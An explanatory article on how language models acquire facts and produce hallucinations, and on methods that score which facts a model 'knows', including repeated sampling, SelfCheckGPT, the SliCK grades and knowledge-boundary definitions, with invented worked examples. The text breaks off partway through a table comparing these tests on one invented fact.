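# Known and unknown regions of a language model's knowledge, and whether training can move the boundary

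## How a language model comes to hold facts and to state false ones

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer many factual questions without looking anything up. They can correctly name the capital of Peru or the author of *Frankenstein* and then, in the same tone, give the wrong birthday for a minor scientist. Researchers often picture a boundary between the facts a model knows and the facts it doesn't, with false answers marking the unknown side. If that is right, training the model on the facts it gets wrong should shrink the unknown side. Whether this works depends on whether a false answer shows that the model doesn't know the fact, and on whether the model loses old facts as it gains new ones.

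### Predicting the next token

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, uses the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It answers a question such as "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" the same way, without consulting a list of authors. A good model gives "Charles" a high probability after the question, and then "Darwin" a high probability once "Charles" has been added.

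A neural network computes the probabilities using its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Large models have billions or even trillions of them, and training sets their values. During training, the model predicts each token of real text in turn. The training program then calculates a penalty called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.8 if that probability was 0.44, and about 2.5 if it was 0.08. The program shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody enters facts as records, but a model that has somehow stored who wrote *A Room of One's Own* will predict sentences about that book better than one that has not, so training a model to predict well also pushes it to store facts.

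Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, observed this in small models of 44 million parameters. They trained the models on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. No attribute followed from any other, so a model could predict one reliably only if it had stored it. Earlier research had traced roughly how such models recall a fact. An early layer gathers the parts of a person's name at the name's last token. The feed-forward layers then work much like a database, with the name as the key and the stored facts about that person as the value. A late layer selects the attribute the sentence calls for.

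The models learned in three stages. They first picked up general statistics, such as which birthplaces were common. Their performance then stalled at the level of an ideal guesser who knows those statistics but nothing about any individual, and the stall lasted longer when the data contained more people. They began to connect particular people with particular attributes only after the stall. To find out what happened during it, Zucchet and colleagues restarted training from scratch but supplied the attention patterns (which earlier tokens the network draws on at each step) of a model that had already passed that stage. With those patterns supplied, training no longer stalled. A model therefore seems to need a mechanism for looking up a name before it can store much under that name.

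### Why rare facts fare worse

Each time a fact appears in the training text, training adjusts the model's parameters slightly towards reproducing it, while the rest of the text moves the same parameters in other directions. A country's capital gets many thousands of these adjustments, but a birthday that appears on one web page may get only one.

Language models answer questions about a fact much more accurately when many training documents mention it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took trivia questions and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got 25% of the questions right where there were about ten such documents and more than 55% where there were 10,000. Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder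 in themselves, since human annotators did best on the questions with the fewest documents, though the comparison is loose because the annotators had the source text in front of them. For better evidence, the team trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus, then trained another after deleting every document they had linked to a sample of the questions. Accuracy dropped markedly on questions that originally had many documents and hardly at all on those with few, where accuracy was already low. The document counts are rough (in a hand check of 300 documents, about 60% held relevant information), but it is hard to see what else would produce that pattern.

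*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the link between how often a fact appears and whether a model can recall it shows up early in pretraining and then strengthens. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) compared models of several designs and sizes, all trained on the same text, and found that most did about equally well on common facts but differed notably on rare ones. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that a model kept both learning and forgetting facts as pretraining proceeded, and that some of the facts it forgot were ones that appeared very often.

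In the strongest recent models, much of the disadvantage of rare facts seems to have moved from storage to recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) counted a fact as encoded if a model could complete it when given the original passage up to that point. Google's Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts they took from little-read Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read pages. But when they asked ordinary questions about the encoded facts and allowed no intermediate reasoning, the model recalled only 63.3% of the rare ones, against 84.6% of the popular ones. Even little-read Wikipedia pages are more prominent than a birthday that the web mentions once, so facts of that kind are probably harder for models.

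### The stages of training

Developers train a modern chatbot in stages, all of which adjust the same parameters. Pretraining, the long first stage, is the next-token prediction described above, applied to an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. It supplies most of the facts the model holds. The result, a base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions or requests. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

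Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. In the most common form, instruction tuning, the examples are questions or commands paired with good responses, and the model learns to predict the response. Researchers can also fine-tune a model on new facts in the hope that it will learn them.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses instead of copying text. The training program scores them, and the parameters shift so that high-scoring responses become more probable. If a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, the score can be whether the answer is correct. Otherwise, developers often use preferences, where people or other models pick the better of two responses and training makes the chosen one more probable. These preferences influence how a model behaves when it lacks a fact. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the chosen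 response defines malaria and the rejected one is an admission of not knowing what it is. In another, about whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, the chosen response is false. They note that such pairs still seem to help as long as the chosen response is better than the rejected one.

Unlike training, text in a prompt does not change a model's parameters. If a user pastes in a biography, or the chatbot searches the web, as many can, a correct answer about the subject doesn't show that the parameters hold the fact. The model does not retain information from the conversation after it ends.

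### Runs and seeds

A training run is one complete execution of a training procedure, from a starting model to a final one. In pretraining, the parameters start as random numbers, and the program shuffles the text. In fine-tuning, the starting parameters come from the existing model, so the randomness comes mainly from the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Changing only the seed repeats the same procedure with different random choices.

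How much repeated training runs differ depends on what one measures. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the loss of a 300-million-parameter model varied across seeds with a standard deviation of only about 0.008, and that changing only the starting parameters or only the data order produced nearly as much variation as changing both. Test scores can vary more. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found large differences between seeds in 1.3-billion-parameter models, even with the data order fixed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which covered ten seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters, found mostly consistent overall accuracy, apart from two runs that went visibly wrong. However, agreement between seeds on multiple-choice questions settled at about 0.5, where 1 means identical answers and 0 means no more agreement than chance,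 so two models can earn nearly the same score while choosing different answers to many of the questions.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, examined the same family of models token by token. Models that differed only in their seed came to make similar predictions for frequent words, but their predictions for rare words differed more at the end of training than at the start. Obscure facts tend to depend on rare words, such as surnames and the names of villages, so which of these facts a small model learns may be partly luck. Larger models in the family became more alike late in training, and the effect may be weaker in models of commercial size.

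### One birthday, ten answers

Chance enters a second time when a finished model answers a question. The network gives each token $i$ a score $u_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. The software then usually samples, drawing a token at random according to these probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's worked example, "So long and thanks for", the probability of "all" is 0.44 at a temperature of 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1, while at 10 the four words each have a probability close to 0.25. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so gives the same answer every time.

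A language model sampled at an ordinary temperature can give different answers to the same question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

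Three answers are few, so take an invented case with ten. A minor poet was born on 9 October. Someone asks a model for the date ten times, each time in a new conversation, and gets:

> 3 July, 9 October, 15 June, 9 October, "I don't know", 1 January, 21 March, 9 October, 12 May, 3 July

Three of the model's ten answers give the poet's correct birthday. If its guesses were spread evenly over the year, the chance of three or more correct answers would be about two in a million, so the parameters must hold something about the date. Anyone who had asked only once would most likely have seen a false date and concluded that the model does not hold the fact. Greedy decoding might well return 9 October every time and make the fact look secure. For another poet, it could return the same wrong date all ten times.

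Whether a model knows a fact therefore depends on its distribution of answers, and a yes or no requires a threshold. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) sets one on the probability of the right answer. Calderon and colleagues ask each question eight times at a temperature of 1 and count a fact as known only if more than half of the gradable answers are right. The poet's birthday would fail that test but pass one that required only one correct answer in ten.

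### Hallucinations and refusals

Six of the ten replies about the poet are hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers given as if true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines the word in nearly the same way, but usage varies. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes from a lecture by Kalai, counts any false information that a model outputs. Zucchet and colleagues use the word for overconfident predictions about people absent from the training data, and they found that these began as soon as their models had learned facts about anyone.

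A model can hallucinate even when it isn't missing a fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time, although the word was in the question. False answers about birthdays more plausibly originate in the training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that facts that appear only once in that data make some false answers unavoidable after pretraining, whereas models seldom get country capitals wrong.

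The remaining reply, "I don't know", is a refusal, a reply that declines to answer. (The same word covers a model's declining a harmful request, which has nothing to do with knowledge.) How often a model refuses depends heavily on its training, and this distorts any attempt to read ignorance off false answers. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of some 4,300 short factual questions:

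| Model | Right | False | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini gave nearly three times as many false answers as the newer model but also slightly more correct ones, so false answers alone are a poor measure of how many facts a model lacks.

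## The map of the Known and the Unknown

Someone who doesn't know the right answer to a question can still ask a model several times and see whether its replies agree. In *Into the Unknown*, Ferdinan, Kocoń and Kazienko (2024) used this check to map what a model knows. They wanted to build a self-learning model that finds the gaps in its own knowledge, looks up the missing facts and trains on them. Fine-tuning on facts a model already has wastes computing power, so they first needed a way to separate those facts from the ones it lacks.

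### The definitions

The Human Knowledge Space is an abstract space that contains everything people know. Each point in it is a vector (a list of numbers that act as coordinates) and represents one atomic piece of knowledge. For a given model, the Known is the area of the space where the model does not hallucinate, and the Unknown is the area where it does. A Point in the Known is abbreviated PiK. A Point in the Unknown, or PiU, represents something the model lacks and ought to learn.

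A hallucination score $h(x)$ between 0 and 1 determines where a point $x$ belongs. A score of 0 is supposed to mean certain knowledge and a score of 1 no knowledge at all. With the threshold at 0.5, and $HKS$ for the Human Knowledge Space:

$$\text{Known} = \{x \in HKS : h(x) < 0.5\}$$

$$\text{Unknown} = \{x \in HKS : h(x) \geq 0.5\}$$

Every point has one score, which places it in either the Known or the Unknown, but not both. Training can change a point's score and so move it from one set to the other.

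Here, "hallucinate" refers to inconsistent answers rather than its usual meaning of false ones, because $h(x)$ compares an answer only with the model's other answers, never with the truth. In the Faculty of Information and Communication Technology's interview *From Hallucinations to (Self)Awareness of AI* (2024), Jan Kocoń likened the method to repeatedly asking an interrogated person the same question. He added that the method also counts creative answers as hallucinations, since they naturally differ each time.

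### How the score works

The score comes from SelfCheckGPT, a method that Manakul, Liusie and Gales published in 2023. It needs no access to a model's parameters and no answer key. Ferdinan and colleagues used it as follows:

1. The model answers the question once by greedy decoding. This is the main answer, and it can run to 128 tokens.
2. The model answers the same question ten more times, sampling at a temperature of 1.
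3. A second, smaller model compares each sentence of the main answer with each of the ten sampled answers and gives a probability that they contradict each other.
4. The program averages these probabilities.

For a main answer of $m$ sentences, with $r_i$ for the $i$-th sentence and $s_n$ for the $n$-th sampled answer, the score is

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{10}\sum_{n=1}^{10}P(\text{contradict} \mid r_i, s_n)$$

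The second model is an entailment model, which estimates whether one text supports another. Hugging Face's *DeBERTa-v3 (large) fine-tuned to Multi-NLI (MNLI)* describes the one released for SelfCheckGPT. Its developers trained it on pairs of texts with three labels (entail, neutral and contradict) and then removed the neutral output, so the other two probabilities add up to 1. As a result, even a sampled answer unrelated to the main answer gets some probability of contradiction. In the page's example, one text reports that the footballer Kyle Walker will remain Manchester City's captain after stories about his private life, and the other states that he has a personal issue. The model gives a probability of 0.708 that the first text supports the second and 0.292 that it contradicts it.

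Take the invented poet again. Suppose the main answer is the correct one, "The poet was born on 9 October", and the ten sampled answers are the ones listed earlier. With invented probabilities, the sum looks like this:

| Sampled answer | How many | Probability of contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October | 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Another date | 6 | 0.98 | 5.88 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
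| All | 10 | | 6.54 |

Dividing by ten gives a score of 0.654, so the birthday is a Point in the Unknown, although the main answer is right. A false date that the model repeated every time would score close to 0 and count as known. Such errors can become established during training. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models' scores on facts they had hallucinated generally rose after the models generated them.

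### Finding unknown points and training on them

Nobody can list every point in the Human Knowledge Space, so the method needs a supply of questions to test. Ferdinan and colleagues propose four sources, all run by a control program that they call the oracle, which does not contain any answers.

- **Trending topics.** The program fetches currently popular topics from an outside service, and the model writes a specific question about each.
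- **Open questions.** The model proposes topics, then writes a question that it believes it cannot answer.
- **Question words.** The model proposes topics, then writes six questions, beginning with what, who, why, where, when and how.
- **Random topics.** The program stores a large collection of topics as vectors, picks a random point among them and hands the model the nearest topics to write a question about.

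They tried these on six open models, collecting 3,000 questions per model from each source except trending topics, which supplied 576. Three of the models descend from the same pretrained one, Mistral-7B: the base model itself, a version with instruction tuning and a version trained on preferences. The share of questions that landed in the Unknown differed enormously between them:

| Version of Mistral-7B | Trending topics | Open questions | Question words | Random topics |
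|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 79% | 81% | 82% | 76% |
| Instruction-tuned | 26% | 29% | 17% | 31% |
| Preference-trained | 12% | 4% | 8% | 18% |

These figures depend on the questions each model wrote for itself, so they don't measure the size of its Unknown. A model that writes easy questions gets a small Unknown share. The preference-trained version was told to write questions it could not answer, but it answered 96% of them consistently enough to put them in the Known. Phi-3-mini, which is about half the size, had an Unknown share that rounded to 0% on both random and trending topics, and it surely lacks more than that. The differences between the three versions are also hard to attribute to knowledge, because most of a model's facts come from pretraining, which all three share. Fine-tuning is unlikely to have supplied the answers to most of what the base model appeared to lack.

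The self-learning loop starts with questioning. An optional filter removes questions that are pointless or outside the subject the model should learn. The program then looks for answers to the remaining questions from a search engine, a wiki, human experts or another language model. Finally, the model trains on the answers, which should turn PiUs into PiKs, and the loop starts again with new questions.

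Ferdinan and colleagues ran one full cycle on the instruction-tuned Mistral, using random topics. Of the 3,000 questions, 2,070 fell in the Known and 930 in the Unknown. They removed a few duplicates from the 930 and had OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much stronger model, answer the rest. Training Mistral on those answers reduced its average hallucination score on the same questions from 0.73 to 0.30.

### Whether facts are atomic

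A model's knowledge doesn't divide into atomic points that could be counted, because facts imply other facts. If Charles Darwin was born on 12 February 1809, then he was born in February, in 1809, before 1810, and so on without end. If each of these facts is a point, a single birthday contains endlessly many. Treating only the full date as a point doesn't make it atomic, since a model can know part of the date.

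Suppose a model gives ten different dates for the poet's birthday, all in October. These answers contradict each other, so the score is high. If asked only for the month, the model might answer October every time and score close to 0. The same stored information would then put the birthday in the Unknown under the first question and in the Known under the second.

One could treat the date and the month as two points. This keeps the definitions intact, but the points are no longer independent, which matters when counting them before and after training. Teaching a model one date could turn the points for the day, the month and the season into PiKs together, so a count would show several gains when the model had learned one thing.

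In practice, the method scores a question, but Ferdinan and colleagues use $x$ both for the question and for the piece of knowledge behind it. The two don't always match, because answering a "why" or "how" question can require a dozen facts, and the score averages over every sentence of the reply. If the main answer about the poet had included a second sentence, "The poet published little", and the sampled answers mostly agreed with it, that sentence might score 0.04. The average would then drop from 0.654 to about 0.35, moving the question into the Known even though the model was no surer of the birthday.

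Some questions have no factual basis. In the full-cycle example that Ferdinan and colleagues print, the random topics were "bone of contention", "Andrew D. White" and "conflict". The model combined them into a question about White's role in the "Bone of Contention" conflict between the United States and Great Britain. The phrase means any subject of dispute, but the model used it as the name of a conflict. Its main answer called White the American minister to Mexico and mentioned a border between Nicaragua and Honduras. The score was 0.993, so the question went into the Unknown as knowledge to acquire.

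The filter in the loop is meant to catch questions like this (their example is how fast cats fly on Mars), but they left it out of their experiments and treated every question as valid. Kocoń gives a subtler example in the interview, asking who will be president of the United States in 2050. A model that can't answer has a real gap in its knowledge, but nobody can fill it until then. By definition the Unknown contains only human knowledge, so neither question belongs in it, but the score alone can't exclude them.

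### Whether the threshold is more than a convention

Ferdinan and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.5 because it lies midway between 0 and 1, and they call it "intuitive and reasonable". When answers are short and the entailment model is confident, $h(x)$ is roughly the share of sampled answers that contradict the main one, so a score below 0.5 means that most of them agree with it. But a model's knowledge does not change sharply at 0.5, so a fact on which 45% of the answers disagree is hardly different from one on which 55% do.

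Ten samples are also too few to place such facts reliably. Suppose 40% of a model's answers would contradict its main answer over a very large number of samples, which puts the fact in the Known. In a set of ten, six or more answers will contradict the main answer about one time in six, putting the fact in the Unknown. About one time in five, exactly five will contradict it, and small differences in the entailment model's probabilities will decide which side the fact falls on. Many facts near the threshold would therefore switch sides if someone ran the test again on the same model.

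Lowering the temperature also makes more points count as known, because it reduces the scores. Near zero, almost the whole Unknown would disappear without any change to the model's parameters. A threshold of 0.5 can therefore be interpreted only together with the temperature, which Ferdinan and colleagues set to 1.

Other researchers who rely on repeated sampling have expressed similar reservations. *BeHonest* (2024), a benchmark for honesty in language models, calls drawing a model's precise knowledge boundary "a significant challenge" and offers sampling as an approximation. *SKILL-RAG* (2025) criticises an earlier method for using thresholds to split questions into known and unknown, which it says overlooks degrees of familiarity. The SelfCheckGPT paper mainly tests how well the method ranks sentences and passages by factuality, which doesn't require a threshold.

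A training program still needs a cut-off to decide which questions to include. It is safer to report the scores themselves, or to repeat the count with cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7 and check whether the conclusion holds.

### Whether distance matters

Ferdinan and colleagues draw the Known as dark green patches with dashed borders in a lighter Unknown, as on a map. On a real map, knowing the terrain at one spot helps to predict the terrain nearby. Their formulas, however, contain no distances, so moving every point to a random position would leave the same facts in the Known and the Unknown.

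Their software uses vectors in two places. To choose random topics, it looks up the topics nearest to a random point. To measure how varied a model's questions are, it groups questions with similar vectors and counts the groups. Neither use affects $h(x)$, and the program never uses the score of one question to estimate the score of another. It isn't obvious that it could, at least with vectors that reflect wording. "When was Charles Darwin born?" is close in wording to the same question about an obscure poet, but a model may know Darwin's birth date but not the poet's.

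Two experiments suggest that a model's gaps cluster to some extent. In *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) started with 40 paragraphs from Wikipedia and tested a model on 25 multiple-choice questions about each. They then looked for paragraphs whose vectors were close to those of paragraphs on which the model had got more than half the questions wrong, tested 40 of these, and continued in the same way for 20 rounds. The error rate rose as the search went on but barely rose when they picked paragraphs at random, so paragraphs near a failure must be more likely than average to produce another.

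Song and colleagues also plotted the failures and found clusters that differed by model and subject. Failures by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini were concentrated in culture and the arts. These clusters are weaker evidence, because a search that moves from each failure to similar paragraphs tends to produce clusters anyway. The team also could not draw a sharp border around the failures, because a small model they trained to predict them stayed below 70% accuracy.

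In *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models*, Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2025) measured distance differently, using knowledge graphs, databases that link people, places and things by relations such as "son of". They asked five models whether statements from these graphs were true, and scored each item by the share of its statements that a model accepted. Linked items had more similar scores than items picked at random. Their similarity was typically around 0.8, where 1 means identical. Some of that difference comes from the scoring method, because the statement that links two items counts towards both of their scores, while random pairs seldom share a statement.

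Links between facts evidently help predict gaps in the model's knowledge, but not by much. Sahu and colleagues chose 4,000 statements for fine-tuning, aiming to include as many as possible that the model did not already accept. Such statements made up 54.4% of the set on average with random choice, 57.4% with a predictor that ignored the links, and 61.2% with one that used them. Rarity may explain a good part of this improvement, as obscure people tend to be linked to other obscure people and places, and models do worse on all of them.

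### What the picture is useful for

Without the geometry, the map is a list of questions, each with a score for one model under one procedure. That is enough for Ferdinan and colleagues' purpose, which is to avoid training a model on questions it already answers consistently. It would also serve their proposal for two models that teach each other, where the second supplies an answer only if the question is in the first model's Unknown and its own Known. Because the score needs only a model's replies, it works on commercial models whose parameters are secret and on questions that nobody has answered in advance. Tests that check replies against a right answer need more preparation, and they can label the same fact differently.

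On a fixed list of questions, the Known grows by the number that training moves in from the Unknown, minus the number it moves out. Training on unknown facts is meant to move questions in, but it can also move some out, because it changes parameters that the model uses for other facts. Finding the net change for the instruction-tuned Mistral would mean scoring all 3,000 questions again after training, including the 2,070 that started in the Known.

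## What counts as knowing a fact

Scoring all 3,000 questions again would show how many facts had crossed the boundary, but only as defined by the hallucination score. Other researchers test for knowledge in other ways, and a fact can count as known under one test and unknown under another even though the model hasn't changed. Choosing a test requires deciding what a correct answer must show, which philosophers were arguing about long before language models existed.

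### Why a lucky answer is not knowledge

A model that picks a month at random will get a poet's birth month right about one time in twelve, but hardly anyone would say it knew the month when it did. Philosophers mostly agree that a lucky guess isn't knowledge, but they disagree about what it lacks. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) translates five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions for a language model. Crispin Sartwell defines knowledge as true belief, and he doesn't count a guess as a belief because a belief has to fit into a system of related beliefs. A more traditional definition also requires a justification, which a guess doesn't have. Linda Zagzebski requires intellectual virtue, meaning that the person aims at the truth and reaches it because of that aim.

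A justified belief can still be true only by luck, as Edmund Gettier argued in 1963. In a well-known example of the problem, a man sees what looks like a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. The animal is a dog, but his belief happens to be true because a real sheep is standing out of his sight.

A language model can be right in a similar way. Suppose it gives Poland as the birthplace of a certain Kowalski because most of the Kowalskis in its training text were born there. The answer may be true, and the surname is reasonable evidence for it, but the model would have given the same answer for a Kowalski born in Chicago. The small models that Zucchet and colleagues trained went through a similar stage, in which they had learned which birthplaces were common but nothing about any individual. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the idea to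 models that act correctly but explain their actions wrongly, and warns against relying on systems whose successes are systematically lucky.

If a model guesses the same answer every time, repeating the question won't expose the guess, but rewording it sometimes will. Fierro and colleagues describe a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. Many studies count a fact as known after a single correct completion, so they would credit this model with knowing the capital.

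Reliability across phrasings is a sensible test of knowledge, but it doesn't prove knowledge and isn't strictly necessary for it. The guess about Kowalski would stay the same however the question was worded. People who know a name sometimes fail to recall it when asked one question, then recall it immediately when asked another. A model can also fail on a new wording because it misreads the question.

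A definition of knowledge can also require the model to get a fact's consequences right. The strictest definition that Fierro and colleagues considered, based on Sartwell's, requires the model to believe everything that follows from the fact and nothing that contradicts it. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model confirmed the fact and said that platypuses have fur and lay eggs, but it failed because it also said that mammals do not lay eggs. It passed when they required only a sound explanation. It also passed under a practical definition, drawn from J. L. Austin, that requires the model to get the relevant consequences right only most of the time.

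The contradiction is poor evidence that the model didn't know what a platypus is. Plenty of people who know about platypuses would also say that mammals don't lay eggs, because they take the question to be about mammals in general. The strict definition would also imply that people know very little, because nobody believes every consequence of what they know.

Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists. The definition based on virtue was among the most popular; 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists agreed with it. Only 11% of the philosophers thought that language models of the time knew anything, compared with 34% of the computer scientists. The virtue definition is hard to apply because a tester would need to find out what caused each answer. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, also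 looks inside the model, and proposes using the philosopher Martin Davies's notion of tacit knowledge to identify meaningful representations there. Researchers who have to label thousands of facts usually rely on behaviour instead, and count how often the model gets each one right.

### Four grades from repeated prompting

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted facts into four grades using a scheme they call SliCK. They used PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. Since a base model doesn't reliably answer questions, they put four example questions of the same kind, with answers, before each question. For instance, "Where is Paris located?" would follow four other location questions and their answers. They drew ten such sets of examples at random, and with each set they collected one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled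 at a temperature of 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per fact.

They write $P_{\text{Correct}}$ for the probability that the model gives the right answer when the set of examples is random, and estimate it by the share of right answers, separately for greedy decoding and for sampling:

| Grade | $P_{\text{Correct}}$, greedy | $P_{\text{Correct}}$, sampled | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 1 | any | 24% |
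| MaybeKnown | between 0 and 1 | any | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | 0 | above 0 | 17% |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 | 36% |

Facts in the first three grades count as known. The fact that Ernest Holmes founded Science of Mind was HighlyKnown. The capital of Toledo District in Belize was MaybeKnown, because the greedy answer was sometimes Punta Gorda, which is correct, and sometimes Belmopan. Scott McGrew's occupation was WeaklyKnown, because the greedy answers included film director and actor, but the correct answer, journalist, appeared among the samples.

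The solved examples changed but the wording of the question did not, so a HighlyKnown grade does not show that the model can answer a rephrased question. Changing the examples still mattered, because with fewer than ten sets the Unknown grade included more facts that the model could answer after fine-tuning on other facts, which suggests that it already knew them.

One right answer in 160 samples is enough for a fact to count as WeaklyKnown, which is a very low bar. If a model knew nothing about a birthday and spread its guesses evenly over the year, 160 guesses would include the right date more than a third of the time. Occupations are even easier to guess by chance. Gekhman and colleagues argue that a model that sometimes gives the right answer must have some association with the fact, but the association could be as loose as the one between the surname Kowalski and Poland. Guessing may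 also inflate the top grade, HighlyKnown. A place's name often reveals its country, and in their training data, 56% of the questions about which country a place is in were HighlyKnown, compared with 3% of the questions about where a person was educated.

A fact can also be classed as Unknown when the model knows it. One of the paper's examples of an Unknown fact is the location of Benedict, where the expected answer was Hubbard County, Minnesota. Several American places share that name, so a model could know where the Minnesotan one is and still answer about another. The program also marked an answer right only if it matched the expected text exactly. The team checked 100 answers that the program had marked wrong and found that 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer, and four were more or less specific than expected. They call assessing a model's knowledge an open problem,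 because there is no independent record of what a model knows to check a method against.

### One success or no failures

A single fact can be put as many different questions. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* builds its definitions on this, writing $Q_k$ for all the question-and-answer pairs that express a piece of knowledge $k$, and $\hat{Q}_k$ for the limited selection that someone actually tests. It then distinguishes three boundaries, each inside the next:

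- **The outward boundary** contains the knowledge for which the model gets every tested pair right.
- **The parametric boundary** contains the knowledge that the model's parameters hold, which at least one pair in $Q_k$ could bring out.
- **The universal boundary** contains everything that people know and can express as questions and answers.

Getting a pair right means giving the correct answer a probability above a threshold $\epsilon$. For a model with parameters $\theta$, the conditions for the two inner boundaries are

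$$\text{Parametric: } \exists (q,a) \in Q_k,\; P_\theta(a \mid q) > \epsilon$$

$$\text{Outward: } \forall (q,a) \in \hat{Q}_k,\; P_\theta(a \mid q) > \epsilon$$

where $\exists$ means "there is at least one" and $\forall$ means "for every". Knowledge inside the parametric boundary but outside the outward one is prompt-sensitive: the model has it, but some of the tested questions fail to bring it out. Ferdinan, Kocoń and Kazienko's Human Knowledge Space corresponds roughly to the universal boundary. Their Known is closest to the outward one with a single question per fact, except that they never check the answer against the truth.

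Adding a question to the test can shrink the region inside the outward boundary but never enlarge it, so a more thorough tester will find that the same model knows less. A single correct answer places a fact inside the parametric boundary, but repeated failures can't show that it lies outside, because a wording nobody tried might have worked. The parametric definition must also limit which prompts are allowed, because a model that has never come across a poet can still give her birthday if the prompt mentions it.

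Calderon and colleagues turned the contrast between "some" and "every" into a practical test. In one task, the model completes the original passage, which is cut off before the answer. In another, it answers a question added to the end of the same text. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either task. It counts as known only if the model correctly answers four questions without the passage. Two direct questions ask for whatever the passage mentions later, and two reverse questions ask for what it mentions first. For example, one fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The direct questions ask for the bassist, and the reverse questions ask for the band.

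With $g(q)$ for the share of right answers to a prompt, $E_f$ for the two tasks with the passage and $Q_f$ for the four questions, the definitions are

$$\text{Encoded: } \exists q \in E_f,\; g(q) > 0.5$$

$$\text{Known: } \forall q \in Q_f,\; g(q) > 0.5$$

The two rules differ deliberately. Reproducing a fact once in a helpful context is evidence that the model has stored it, but someone who relies on the model needs it to answer correctly however they phrase the question. The rules would produce a gap even if the passage made no difference. Suppose a model had a 50% chance of being right each time it answered any of the six prompts. With eight answers per prompt, it would get more than half right on a given prompt 36% of the time. It would therefore pass at least one of the two encoding tasks 59% of the time, but all four questions less than 2% of the time. The effect is small for facts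 that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, and Calderon and colleagues found that their main conclusions held under five other thresholds, the strictest being 0.99.

The direction of a question matters more than its wording in this test. The team compared the two wordings of each question in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. In the larger models, 40–50% of the failures involved only the reverse questions, so a test without them would count many of those facts as known. The wording result is about overall success rates, so individual facts could still pass in one wording and fail in the other, as long as about as many did the opposite.

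The score $g(q)$ leaves out refusals, so a model that replied "I don't know" seven times and gave the right answer once would get a perfect 1. This hardly matters in the data of Calderon and colleagues, where the grader marked almost all replies as simply right or wrong. It would matter for a model that declines half the questions, as one of OpenAI's models did on SimpleQA.

### One fact, labelled under each test

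In this example, the invented poet is named Ada Verrin and founded a magazine called *Saltmarsh*. A model has read one article about her, and testing it gives the results below. The success rates come from sampling a very large number of answers at a temperature of 1. The greedy answers come from prompting the model with each of ten sets of solved examples, as in SliCK. The entailment model is confident, so $h(x)$ equals the share of sampled answers that contradict the main one. At a temperature of 0.5, the model sometimes gets the third question right but never the fourth.

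| Prompt | Right answers | Greedy answers right | SliCK grade | $h(x)$ and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The article, up to "she founded the magazine" | 95% | | | |
| Which magazine did Ada Verrin found? | 85% | 10 of 10 | HighlyKnown | 0.15, Known |
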